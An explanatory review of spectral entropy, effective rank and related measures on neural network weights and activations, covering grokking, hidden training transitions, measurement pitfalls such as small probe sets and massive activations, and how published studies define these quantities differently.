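# Spectral entropy of neural network weights and activations as a sign of structural change during training

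## Weights, activations and what a spectrum shows

Spectral entropy measures how evenly a matrix's strength is spread over its independent directions. It is high when many directions carry similar amounts and low when a few carry nearly everything. Researchers compute it repeatedly during training on the matrices inside a neural network, because it sometimes changes while the training loss, the usual measure of progress, hardly does. They hope that such a change marks an internal reorganisation, and ideally that it comes before any change in what the network can do.

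A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, and applies a fixed function to the result (often one that turns negative numbers into zero). The entries of those matrices are the weights. They stay the same from one input to the next, and training changes them. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are the layer's activations, and the vector of them is that input's representation at that layer. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have attention, which lets each position in a text use information from earlier positions, but weights and activations mean the same thing there.

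At each training step the network processes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the right answers. An optimiser then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The loss here is nearly always cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, averaged over examples.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step. Much of the work on language models relies on the public checkpoints of *Pythia* (2023), a suite of open models trained on the same data in the same order. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), each model has 154 checkpoints: step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so for most of the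 run the checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart, and researchers using them can't date a change more precisely than that.

### A cloud of points and its shape

To study how a network's activations are arranged, a researcher chooses a fixed set of inputs, called the probe set, and records one layer's representation of each input at every checkpoint. With N inputs and d numbers per representation, each checkpoint gives a table of N rows and d columns. Each row is a point in d-dimensional space, so the table describes a cloud of N points.

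With two neurons, the cloud can be plotted in two dimensions. Suppose each neuron's activations have variance 1 over the probe set. If the two neurons vary independently, and roughly in a bell curve, the cloud is round and equally wide in every direction. If the second neuron mostly rises and falls with the first, the cloud is a long, tilted ellipse. Neither neuron alone shows this difference, since each has variance 1 in both cases.

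The covariance matrix captures the shape of the cloud. Each entry is the product of two neurons' deviations from their means, averaged over all inputs. The diagonal entries are the variances, and the others show which neurons vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. For the round cloud, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1. For a cigar with covariance 0.9, they are 1.9 and 0.1, so 95% of the variance lies along a single line. The same calculation works in thousands of dimensions.

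A weight matrix maps the sphere of all input vectors of length one to an ellipsoid. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the matrix's singular values, and a large one marks a direction that the matrix amplifies. The eigenvalues of the activation covariance are the squared singular values of the centred activation table, divided by N. Squaring exaggerates differences, so a formula can give different results depending on whether it uses singular values or their squares. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 make up 75% and 25% of their sum, while their squares make up 90% and 10%. The word "spectrum" can refer to either the singular values or the eigenvalues.

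Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that weight spectra and activation spectra are not interchangeable, because a network can rearrange its representations without a proportional change in the spectra of its weight matrices. The two can differ because activations also depend on the inputs. For example, a layer may strongly amplify a direction that no input in the probe set contains.

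### Entropy of a list of shares

In information theory, Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty of a random outcome. For shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to one, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. For a spectrum, the shares are the eigenvalues or singular values divided by their sum.

With four directions and natural logarithms, H reaches its maximum of log 4, about 1.39, when each direction holds a quarter of the variance. It falls to 0.94 if one direction holds 70% and the others 10% each, and to zero if one direction holds everything. The exponential of H is roughly a count of the directions in use (4, about 2.6 and 1 in these cases), and several measures in this field are versions of that count.

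H depends only on the sizes of the shares. A network could replace its dominant direction with a completely different one of equal size without changing H. A flat entropy curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed inside the network, and a falling curve does not show what the remaining directions encode.

### How a smooth loss hides change

The simplest reason a smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes is averaging. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) point out in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that if the loss on each kind of example drops suddenly, but at different times, the average can still fall smoothly. They tested this on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their individual loss curves recovered the digit positions. Splitting each example's loss by the direction the weights were moving also recovered the skill of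 carrying a digit, which the undivided loss curves had not shown.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found the same pattern at a much larger scale. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked the loss on individual tokens in fixed passages. A token's loss typically stayed roughly flat, dropped within a short interval and levelled off at a lower value, with similar timing in runs from different random seeds. They could reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve from the distribution of those learning times and one shared shape for the drop.

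This makes hidden events plausible, but spectral entropy may still miss them because a layer's entropy is also an aggregate. Thousands of small jumps at different times could leave it as smooth as the loss.

A second mechanism involves confidence. A classifier is right as soon as the correct answer gets the highest score, but cross-entropy also depends on the margin. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and studied a window chosen in advance, from update 4,500 to update 12,000. In all 20 runs, the networks classified every training example correctly throughout the window and the training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. Over the same window, the share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Their optimiser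 takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, which keeps the weights moving on a plateau. The experiment therefore shows that features can change while the loss is nearly flat, but not how often this happens under ordinary training.

Sudden changes in behaviour also call for caution, because the choice of score can make them look more abrupt than they are. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a score such as exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer improves smoothly. They add that this does not explain every case, since other researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous measures too. Changes inside a network and changes in its behaviour also need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt, since a mechanism can grow slowly and show up in behaviour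 all at once.

### Grokking and weight decay

The best-studied example of that mismatch is grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the entries in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. The network memorised the training entries first and found the rule much later. The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. For one task, when the training set held around 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from it increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

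Weight decay comes up in almost every account of grokking. It shrinks all weights by a fixed factor at each update, in addition to any change from the loss gradient. With a common learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, the factor is 0.999, so a weight that the loss gradient never changes loses almost two thirds of its size in 1,000 steps. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most of the other interventions they tried. It is less clear whether grokking requires weight decay. Power and colleagues switched it off for their most dramatic curves, to show how late generalisation can begin, whereas Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, saw no grokking without regularisation (any pressure towards simpler solutions, including weight decay).

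Nanda and colleagues also studied what happened during the wait before test accuracy jumped. They analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 and found that it converts numbers to angles and adds them using trigonometric identities. Knowing this mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. The model first memorised the training data, then gradually formed the general mechanism, and finally went through a cleanup phase in which weight decay removed the memorising parts. Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, when the general mechanism was already in place.

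Grokking also occurs outside modular arithmetic and outside neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tasks where it normally appears. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without layers. It is less clear whether results from grokking experiments apply to language models. Barez and colleagues warn that the standard experiments differ from language model training in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes over the data, and that no one has yet shown that the experiments' quantitative conclusions carry over.

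### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the long first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything afterwards that turns this predictor into a usable assistant. Three post-training methods are relevant here.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of objective but uses a much smaller, curated set of instructions and good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on prompts, each paired with a preferred and a rejected response. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model, and so uses human preferences without reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers and a program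 checks them, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Answers that pass earn a reward, and training makes them more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name in an open post-training recipe that applies RLVR after the preference stage.

These methods optimise different things, so their training curves cannot be compared directly with one another or with the pretraining loss, but a spectrum computed on a fixed probe set is comparable across all of them. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, using the last layer's representation of the final token in each input sequence.

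### Three questions for every study

Nanda and colleagues require a hidden progress measure to come before the change in behaviour and be causally linked to it. They derived their measures from a full understanding of one small network. Spectral entropy does not require such understanding, so it is easy to compute and widely applicable, but also easier to over-interpret. The same three questions apply to all the studies in the following sections.

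The lead time is the number of training steps between a change in the measure and the change it is meant to predict, and it depends on how each change is dated. If the second change is dated to when test accuracy reaches 99%, the lead time includes the whole climb to 99%. Warning signs are also easier to identify in hindsight, and Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for early warning comes from analysing saved checkpoints after the outcome was known.

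Spectral entropy is of limited use as a warning sign if it also moves when no change in behaviour follows. The definition of Nanda and colleagues does not cover this, but Truong and colleagues report such a case, in which the entropy of the representations collapsed in MLPs that never grokked.

Without an intervention that changes spectral entropy and tests whether the network's behaviour changes too, a common cause remains possible. Weight decay is the obvious candidate, since it may both shrink a network's minor directions and favour the solution that generalises. Entropy and accuracy would then move together without either causing the other. Such interventions are difficult because it is hard to change a spectrum without changing anything else in the network.

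## The measures and how they are computed

Two papers that report the "effective rank" of a network's representations may use the term for different quantities, so comparing their thresholds or lead times requires checking the formulas first.

### From a matrix to a number

Researchers usually compute spectral entropy from a weight matrix or the covariance matrix of one layer's activations. They find the matrix's spectrum with a standard numerical routine, divide each value by the sum of the values, and take the Shannon entropy H of the resulting shares, with a share of zero contributing zero. Some report H itself, while others report H / log d, where d is the number of dimensions, or exp(H), the effective rank.

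Truong and colleagues apply this method to the layer just before the output. They subtract the mean representation, form the covariance matrix, compute the entropy of the eigenvalue shares and divide it by log d. They also require more probe inputs than dimensions, because otherwise some eigenvalues must be zero.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and its activation covariance has eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1. They add up to 8, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. With natural logarithms, the four terms of the entropy are 0.347, 0.347, 0.260 and 0.260, which gives H = 1.213 nats. With base-2 logarithms, the same spectrum has an entropy of 1.75 bits, so a value of H is hard to interpret unless the paper states the base. The normalised entropy and the effective rank are the same in any base, as long as the whole calculation uses that base.

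Suppose training then concentrates the variance, and the eigenvalues become 7.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The total is still 8, but the first direction now holds 90% of it. The table shows both states, along with two related measures defined below.

| Measure | Eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1 | Eigenvalues 7.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy (nats) | 1.213 | 0.429 |
| Normalised spectral entropy | 0.875 | 0.31 |
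| Effective rank, eigenvalue shares | 3.36 | 1.54 |
| Effective rank, singular-value shares | 3.83 | 2.85 |
| Participation ratio | 2.91 | 1.23 |
| Stable rank | 2.00 | 1.11 |

For a layer of fixed width d, normalised entropy and effective rank carry the same information, since the effective rank equals d raised to the power of the normalised entropy. When researchers compare models of different sizes, the same normalised entropy can correspond to very different effective ranks. For example, a normalised entropy of 0.6 means an effective rank of about 18 in a layer of 128 neurons and about 147 in a layer of 4,096. A threshold set on one measure therefore corresponds to a value of the other that changes with layer width.

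### Weights or activations

Researchers apply the same calculation to weight matrices. Truong and colleagues contrast their measure with an earlier one by DeMoss and colleagues, which takes the entropy of the normalised singular values of each layer's weights. Both papers use the term "spectral entropy". Computing the entropy of weights requires no probe set, because the spectrum of a weight matrix depends only on the parameters.

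The activation spectrum can change while the weight spectrum stays the same. For example, suppose a layer receives two uncorrelated inputs, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 0.25. Its weight matrix doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged, so the outputs have variances 4 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 1.25. If training then changes the matrix so that it doubles the second input and leaves the first unchanged, both outputs have variance 1 and the effective rank rises to 2, the maximum. The singular values of the weight matrix are 2 and 1 in both cases, because they do not depend on which input direction the layer amplifies.

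If the inputs to a linear layer have covariance Σ, its outputs have covariance WΣWᵀ. The output spectrum therefore depends on W, on Σ, and on how the two align. Changes in an earlier layer can alter Σ, and with it the output spectrum, while W stays frozen. Conversely, weight decay can shrink a singular value of W whose direction no probe input contains, which changes the weight spectrum but none of the recorded activations.

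Truong and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes measures of how far a network can be compressed, but not the entropy of its activations, provided that later layers normalise their inputs. This is true of compression measures, but the weight entropy doesn't change either, because the constant cancels out of the weight shares.

### Singular values or their squares

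The formula for effective rank that most machine-learning papers cite comes from signal processing. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli divided the singular values of an arbitrary matrix by their sum and defined the effective rank as the exponential of the resulting entropy. They proved that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, which is the number of non-zero singular values. The two are equal only when all the non-zero singular values are the same. Rescaling, transposing or rotating the matrix does not change its effective rank.

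In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) applied this formula to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, typically by giving similar outputs to two altered versions of the same picture. They put the network's outputs for many images into a table, one row per image, and computed exp(H) from the table's singular values. They added a tiny constant to each share to keep the logarithm finite when a singular value is zero. Their formula, as written, does not subtract the mean.

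In their study of language models, Li and colleagues use the name RankMe for a different quantity, computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. These eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the centred table, up to a constant factor. Li and colleagues cite both earlier papers for the measure, and both citations are right in a sense. A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its singular values equal its eigenvalues. Applying Roy and Vetterli's definition to the covariance matrix therefore gives Li and colleagues' version, while applying it to the table of activations gives Garrido and colleagues' version.

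Squaring the singular values changes the result substantially. In the table above, the same concentration of variance cuts the effective rank by more than half with eigenvalue shares and by a quarter with singular-value shares. The gap widens when a spectrum has a long tail, and Li and colleagues report that the eigenvalues of language-model activations fall off as a power law. For 1,000 eigenvalues that decline as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective rank is about 180 with eigenvalue shares and about 790 with singular-value shares.

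The two versions can move in opposite directions. Take a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1. Its effective rank is 89 with singular-value shares and 20 with squared shares. If training replaced that spectrum with forty equal singular values, both versions would give 40, a fall from 89 in the first case and a rise from 20 in the second. The example is contrived, but it shows that a report of falling effective rank is incomplete unless it specifies which shares were used.

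Closely related measures can have different names. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy of the normalised singular values of a table of representations in *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector* and call it singular value entropy. The exponential of this entropy is the RankMe of Garrido and colleagues, apart from the small constant.

### What the effective rank counts, and where it came from

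Roy and Vetterli wanted a rank that varies smoothly because some signal-processing methods search for the parameter setting at which a matrix loses rank, and ordinary rank, being an integer, gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The usual workaround was to minimise the smallest singular value. In a test on locating two diffusing sources from tomographic measurements, both the smallest singular value and the effective rank identified the right parameter when the data were clean. With a little noise added, the smallest singular value was nearly useless as a guide, but the effective rank still pointed to the right parameter.

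Roy and Vetterli trace the idea that exp(H) counts something to a 1960 paper by L. L. Campbell, which they say had largely gone unnoticed. Their version of his argument starts with R independent random vectors of M numbers each, all with the same covariance matrix. Multiplying one component from each vector gives M^R possible products. Rotating each vector onto the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix turns these products into combinations of uncorrelated coefficients, which can be sorted by variance. Campbell showed that the products can be approximated using only some number K of the coefficients with the largest variance, with an error that vanishes as R grows, and that the R-th root of K tends to exp(H).

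With the four-neuron spectrum above, the product of a hundred such vectors has 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, coefficients. At the limiting rate, about 2¹⁷⁵ of them are needed to reconstruct the data, and the hundredth root of 2¹⁷⁵ is about 3.36. The effective rank is therefore the average number of coefficients needed per vector. It needn't be a whole number because it is an average over long products.

The shares in this argument are shares of variance, which favours the eigenvalue version for activations. The 3.36 in the example is the number of coefficients for the actual cloud of points, whereas the singular-value version would give the number for an imaginary cloud whose variances equalled the real cloud's standard deviations. Garrido and colleagues justify their measure without Campbell's argument. They wanted a smooth substitute for ordinary rank, because a linear classifier can separate more arbitrary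 labellings of a set of points when the points span more dimensions. Across their models, the measure had a correlation of 0.99 with a standard count of singular values above a small threshold.

Roy and Vetterli also remark that most of the properties they proved still hold, with minor modifications, when a different norm is used to scale the singular values. If one counts the non-zero values instead, the effective rank becomes the ordinary rank. Singular values and their squares therefore give two measures from the same family, and the mathematics alone doesn't establish any one measure as correct.

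Other fields arrived at the same quantity independently. Ecologists have long used the exponential of entropy as an effective number of species, with the species' relative abundances as shares. In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, Del Giudice (2020) lists several independent inventions for covariance spectra, including one by Cangelosi and Goriely in the same year as Roy and Vetterli's. He calls the literature "frustratingly disconnected", and the terminology above supports this.

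The corresponding quantity in physics is the von Neumann entropy, which dates from the 1920s. It is the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues of a density matrix, which describes the state of a quantum system. A density matrix equals its own conjugate transpose, has no negative eigenvalues, and has diagonal entries that add up to one. An activation covariance matrix divided by the sum of its diagonal meets the same conditions, so its spectral entropy is mathematically a von Neumann entropy, although the network is not a quantum system. Li and colleagues use that name for their measure.

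Del Giudice warns against reading the count too literally. An ellipsoid can have an effective dimensionality of exactly 2 without looking like a flat disc, for instance when it is long in one direction and moderately thick in the other two. The measure also reflects only linear structure. One number is enough to locate a point on a tightly coiled curve, but the covariance of points along that curve may spread over many directions.

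### The relatives

Most of the alternatives belong to the family of Rényi entropies. The entropy of order q is H_q = log(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q), and its exponential is again a count of directions. As q approaches 1, H_q approaches Shannon entropy. Larger values of q give more weight to the largest shares, so the count falls as q rises unless all the non-zero shares are equal.

At q = 2 the exponential is 1 / Σ pᵢ², the participation ratio, which depends mainly on the leading directions and gives little weight to the tail. As q goes to infinity, only the largest share matters, and the count becomes the total divided by the largest value. Del Giudice computed all three versions on the correlations among 30 personality traits in 617,180 people. The Shannon version gave 17.5 dimensions, the participation ratio 10.8 and the infinite-order version 4.4. He recommends the Shannon version for general use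 and the participation ratio as a cautious lower estimate, and considers the infinite-order version too insensitive for most purposes.

Stable rank equals that infinite-order version when the shares come from squared singular values. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, track both stable rank and effective rank on activations through training, because the two respond to different parts of the spectrum. Stable rank depends on how much one direction dominates, and once the remaining share is small, it barely changes with how that share is distributed. Effective rank, which they compute from singular values, reflects how many directions have some share and can stay high when one direction dominates.

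A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of 2, a participation ratio of about 4, and an effective rank of 20 when computed from shares of the squared singular values or 89 from shares of the singular values themselves. Deleting fifty of the small directions cuts the effective rank of 89 to 41 but lowers the stable rank only from 2 to 1.5. Effective rank is therefore better for detecting the loss of minor directions, as when weight decay removes leftovers from memorisation. Stable rank is good for detecting when a single direction becomes dominant.

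Gowda and Mittal combine stable rank with effective rank to identify networks whose representations have permanently collapsed to a single line, because stable rank alone can't distinguish these from networks with moderately low-rank representations. Their criterion requires a stable rank of at most 1.05 both at its minimum and at the end of training, and an effective rank of at most 1.5 at the end.

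The choice among these measures doesn't always matter. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) studies the effective rank of the embedding matrix, the weights that turn each input symbol into a vector, in networks that grok. The effective rank was still high when test accuracy jumped, and it fell only long afterwards. The participation ratio and stable rank followed the same pattern, so the finding doesn't depend on one formula. Truong also cautions that the small directions may still be needed when effective rank is low, citing work in which a solution that looked low-dimensional stopped working after researchers removed its small singular directions.

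The measure αReQ assumes that the eigenvalues follow a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to 1 / i^α, and estimates the exponent α. To do this, it fits a line to the logarithm of the eigenvalue against the logarithm of its position and takes the slope with its sign reversed. A larger α means that the eigenvalues decline more steeply and variance is more concentrated, so αReQ rises when effective rank falls. With 1,000 dimensions, an exponent of 1 corresponds to an effective rank of about 180 and an exponent of 2 to about 5, when effective rank is computed from eigenvalue shares.

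Li and colleagues note that αReQ, unlike RankMe, doesn't change with the number of dimensions. Widening the layer from 1,000 to 10,000 while keeping the exponent at 1 raises the effective rank from about 180 to about 740, but αReQ remains 1. This makes αReQ useful for comparing models of different sizes, but only where the spectrum follows a power law. Garrido and colleagues found that the power law fitted well when the representations had not collapsed. It failed on collapsed representations, where the spectrum has a plateau followed by a steep drop, and the fit was poor even for the plateau. The fitted exponent therefore doesn't describe the spectrum of collapsed representations, and collapse is what many of these studies aim to detect.

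The two remaining relatives start from similarities between inputs. The matrix-based Rényi entropy uses an N-by-N matrix of similarity scores for every pair of probe inputs, scaled so that its diagonal sums to one. The measure is the Rényi entropy of this matrix's eigenvalues. If the similarity is the dot product of centred representations, the non-zero eigenvalues match those of the covariance matrix, so the order-1 entropy equals the spectral entropy. A non-linear similarity function, such as one that decays with distance, makes the measure respond to non-linear structure too, but it adds a setting for the distance at which two inputs stop counting as similar.

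Diffusion spectral entropy also starts from pairwise similarities, but turns them into the probabilities of a random walk between nearby points. It raises the eigenvalues of this walk to a power t, rescales them to sum to 1, and computes their Shannon entropy. Raising them to a power shrinks the small eigenvalues, which mostly reflect noise, and leaves those near 1 almost unchanged. The walk has one eigenvalue near 1 for each group of points it rarely leaves.

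Suppose the activations for the probe inputs form ten tight clusters along one line. The covariance matrix then has a single large eigenvalue and an effective rank close to 1, while the exponential of the diffusion spectral entropy, at a suitable t, is close to 10. Diffusion spectral entropy depends on how the activations are grouped, and covariance entropy depends on the directions along which the groups lie. As a network learns to sort its inputs into more categories, one entropy could therefore rise while the other falls.

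### What the computation costs

For activations, most of the computation goes into running the model. Li and colleagues use 15,000 text sequences. At 500 tokens each, processing them with a seven-billion-parameter model takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. If each representation has 4,096 numbers, forming the covariance matrix takes about 2.5 × 10¹¹ multiplications, and finding its eigenvalues takes a small multiple of 4,096³, which is about 7 × 10¹⁰. The activations do not all have to fit in memory at once, because the covariance can be accumulated batch by batch.

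Published timings agree with this. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe on 25,600 images in a couple of minutes, and 10,000 images already gave more than 95% of the final value for outputs with 2,048 dimensions. Truong and colleagues report that computing their entropy adds less than 1% to the time of a training step on standard set-ups. Their main experiments use one-layer transformers, so that percentage doesn't apply directly to language models.

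Weight spectra need no forward passes, but a large model has hundreds of weight matrices, and each requires its own singular value decomposition. The computation for each decomposition grows with the cube of the matrix's width. Stable rank avoids most of this computation. As a post on the blog kexue.fm points out, summing the singular values requires finding all of them, but the sum of their squares equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Only the largest singular value then has to be found, which takes less work than finding them all. The participation ratio can also be computed without a decomposition, by squaring the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries and dividing by the sum of the squares of all its entries.

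Numerical precision matters more for singular-value shares than for squared ones. Computing a covariance matrix squares the singular values, so in the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, rounding error obscures any direction whose singular value is below a few ten-thousandths of the largest. This hardly affects squared shares, but thousands of such directions can add up in singular-value shares. Decomposing the table of activations directly is therefore safer, though it takes somewhat more computation.

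## How measurement choices change the number

Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same network and get very different entropies, because the result also depends on how many inputs they recorded, at which layer and token position, and how they processed the activations first. Some of these choices can make entropy fall when the network has not reorganised, and others can hide a real reorganisation.

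### Too few probe inputs

Suppose a layer's activations have d independent directions, each with variance 1, so the effective rank is d. A researcher with N probe inputs can only estimate the covariance, and by chance some directions will appear to have more variance than others. With d = 128 and N = 512, the estimated eigenvalues range from about 0.25 to 2.25, although every true eigenvalue is 1. This spread makes the estimated entropy too low.

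The size of the error is easiest to derive for the participation ratio, which is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The numerator here is d². The denominator equals the squared dot product of two inputs, averaged over all pairs. The squared dot product averages d for two different inputs, but is about d² for an input paired with itself. One pair in N is a self-pair, which adds about d²/N to the denominator. The measured participation ratio is therefore about d² / (d + d²/N), or d / (1 + d/N).

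The effective rank follows from treating each estimated eigenvalue as 1 plus an error, where the errors average zero and have variance d/N. Expanding the entropy to second order in these errors gives log d − d/2N, so the measured effective rank is about d·exp(−d/2N). The higher-order terms cancel when d and N are large, so the formula works down to N = d. With fewer inputs than dimensions, d and N swap places and the effective rank is about N·exp(−N/2d). The table applies these formulas to a perfectly even cloud, whose normalised entropy should be 1.

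| Width d | Probe inputs N | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 64 | 78 | 0.90 |
| 128 | 512 | 102 | 113 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 120 | 124 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 804 | 885 | 0.82 |
| 4,096 | 15,000 | 3,217 | 3,573 | 0.98 |

The second row is the set-up of Truong and colleagues, who record the activations of a 128-neuron layer on 512 training examples. The sampling error in their normalised entropy is at most about 0.026, and it shrinks when the activations use fewer directions. Their entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61, so too small a probe set can't explain the fall. If anything, the error makes the measured fall slightly too small, because it is larger at the start, when the spectrum is more even.

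The number of inputs matters more in comparisons between models of different widths. With 1,000 inputs, the normalized entropy of a 4,096-neuron layer can't exceed about 0.82, even if its activations vary equally in every direction, while that of a 128-neuron layer can get close to 1.

Real representations aren't perfectly even. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived a more general rule for the participation ratio. If its true value is γ and a researcher records a random sample of Q neurons on P inputs, then 1 / (measured value) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ. The rule assumes that P, Q and γ are large and that overall activity is similar across inputs and across neurons. The neuron term matters for brain recordings, which cover only some of the cells. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron, so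 the error comes only from the inputs.

Their correction leaves out the terms in which an input or a neuron is paired with itself. On synthetic data with 50 true dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They then tried it on a Llama 3 language model, using the last token of sentences from a translation dataset with 483 sentences per language. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low at every layer, but it still rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right pattern. This is mildly reassuring when the shape of the curve matters more than its level.

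The correction works because the participation ratio consists of sums of products of activations. Entropy contains a logarithm, so leaving out terms doesn't correct it. When the probe set size N is well above the effective rank, the main error in the entropy is proportional to 1/N, so halving the probe set doubles it. Twice the entropy on the full set minus the entropy on half of it cancels that error. This method is cruder, and Chun and colleagues fairly describe extrapolation of this sort as ad hoc, but it at least shows whether the probe set was large enough.

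### One direction that holds most of the variance

A single dominant direction can distort the measure much more than a small probe set can. For example, if one of 1,000 directions holds 90% of the variance and the other 999 share the rest evenly, the effective rank computed from eigenvalue shares is about 2.8. Removing the dominant direction raises it to 999.

When one of 1,000 directions dominates the spectrum, the effective rank mostly depends on that direction's share. If the share falls from 90% to 80%, the effective rank rises from 2.8 to 6.6, even though the other 999 directions haven't changed relative to one another. If the share stays at 90% but the other 999 collapse onto 100 directions, which would be a drastic reorganisation, the effective rank falls only to 2.2.

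Language models have outliers called massive activations, in which a few neurons take values thousands of times larger than usual at a few token positions. They typically appear on the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that opens the input and carries no content. This token is often also an attention sink, a token to which many attention heads (the units that move information between positions) direct most of their attention. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) connects both massive activations and attention sinks to a marked dip in entropy in the middle layers.

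Another study computed entropy differently from those above. It used the squared singular values of a matrix with one row for each token of a single prompt, and it didn't subtract the mean. Across six models and 7,500 mathematics problems, entropy dropped at the same layers where the norm of the first token's representation grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had a correlation of −0.9.

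One token with a very long representation can keep the entropy of the activations low, however the other tokens are arranged. If the first token's representation has squared length M and the others have a combined squared length R, the largest squared singular value is at least M, so its share of the total is at least M/(M + R). For a given top share, entropy is highest when the other directions split the rest equally, which gives an upper bound. In a 100-token prompt where the first representation is 100 times as long as each of the others, the top share is at least 99%, the entropy is at most 0.14 bits, and the effective rank is at most 1.1.

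The researchers also tested the link by intervening on the models. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations build up in more than one stage, and the dip disappeared only when the researchers blocked every stage. They note exceptions, including models in which the sinks persist after the entropy has recovered, but the interventions are still good evidence that the first token causes most of the dip.

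Later papers agree on the main points. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer and then keep a stable direction, which makes the representations less diverse. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) adds that massive activations occupy nearly the same dimensions regardless of the input, so a researcher can identify those dimensions once and recompute the entropy without them.

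For studies of training, the main concern is when these effects appear. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed one prompt through nine checkpoints of three Pythia models and found that the long first token, the sinks and the dip appeared together by about step 1,000 and then persisted. The previous checkpoint was step 1, so the onset could be anywhere in between. Entropy computed over all the tokens of a prompt should therefore collapse early in pretraining, mostly because of one token that carries no content.

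It is less clear how much dominant directions matter for what a model can do. Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the representations and tested the models on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. The accuracy of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model went from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten directions, it fell to 0.225, about chance. They take this as a reason to use measures based on the whole spectrum. That seems right, but effective rank still weights each direction by its variance, so it gives little weight to the low-variance directions that the model relied on in this test.

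### Layer and token position

Chun and colleagues found that the dimensionality of Llama 3's representations peaks around the middle layers, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy in Llama 3 is lowest there. Both papers cite the same earlier study by Skean and colleagues as a precedent for their opposing results.

The two results are compatible because they come from different tables. Chun and colleagues used the last token of each sentence as a row and subtracted the mean, so their entropy describes how much representations vary between sentences. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used one row per token within a prompt, so their table always included the first token. Given the ablation, that token is the most likely reason for the opposite patterns. The entropy of a layer therefore has no definite meaning until a researcher specifies what the rows are.

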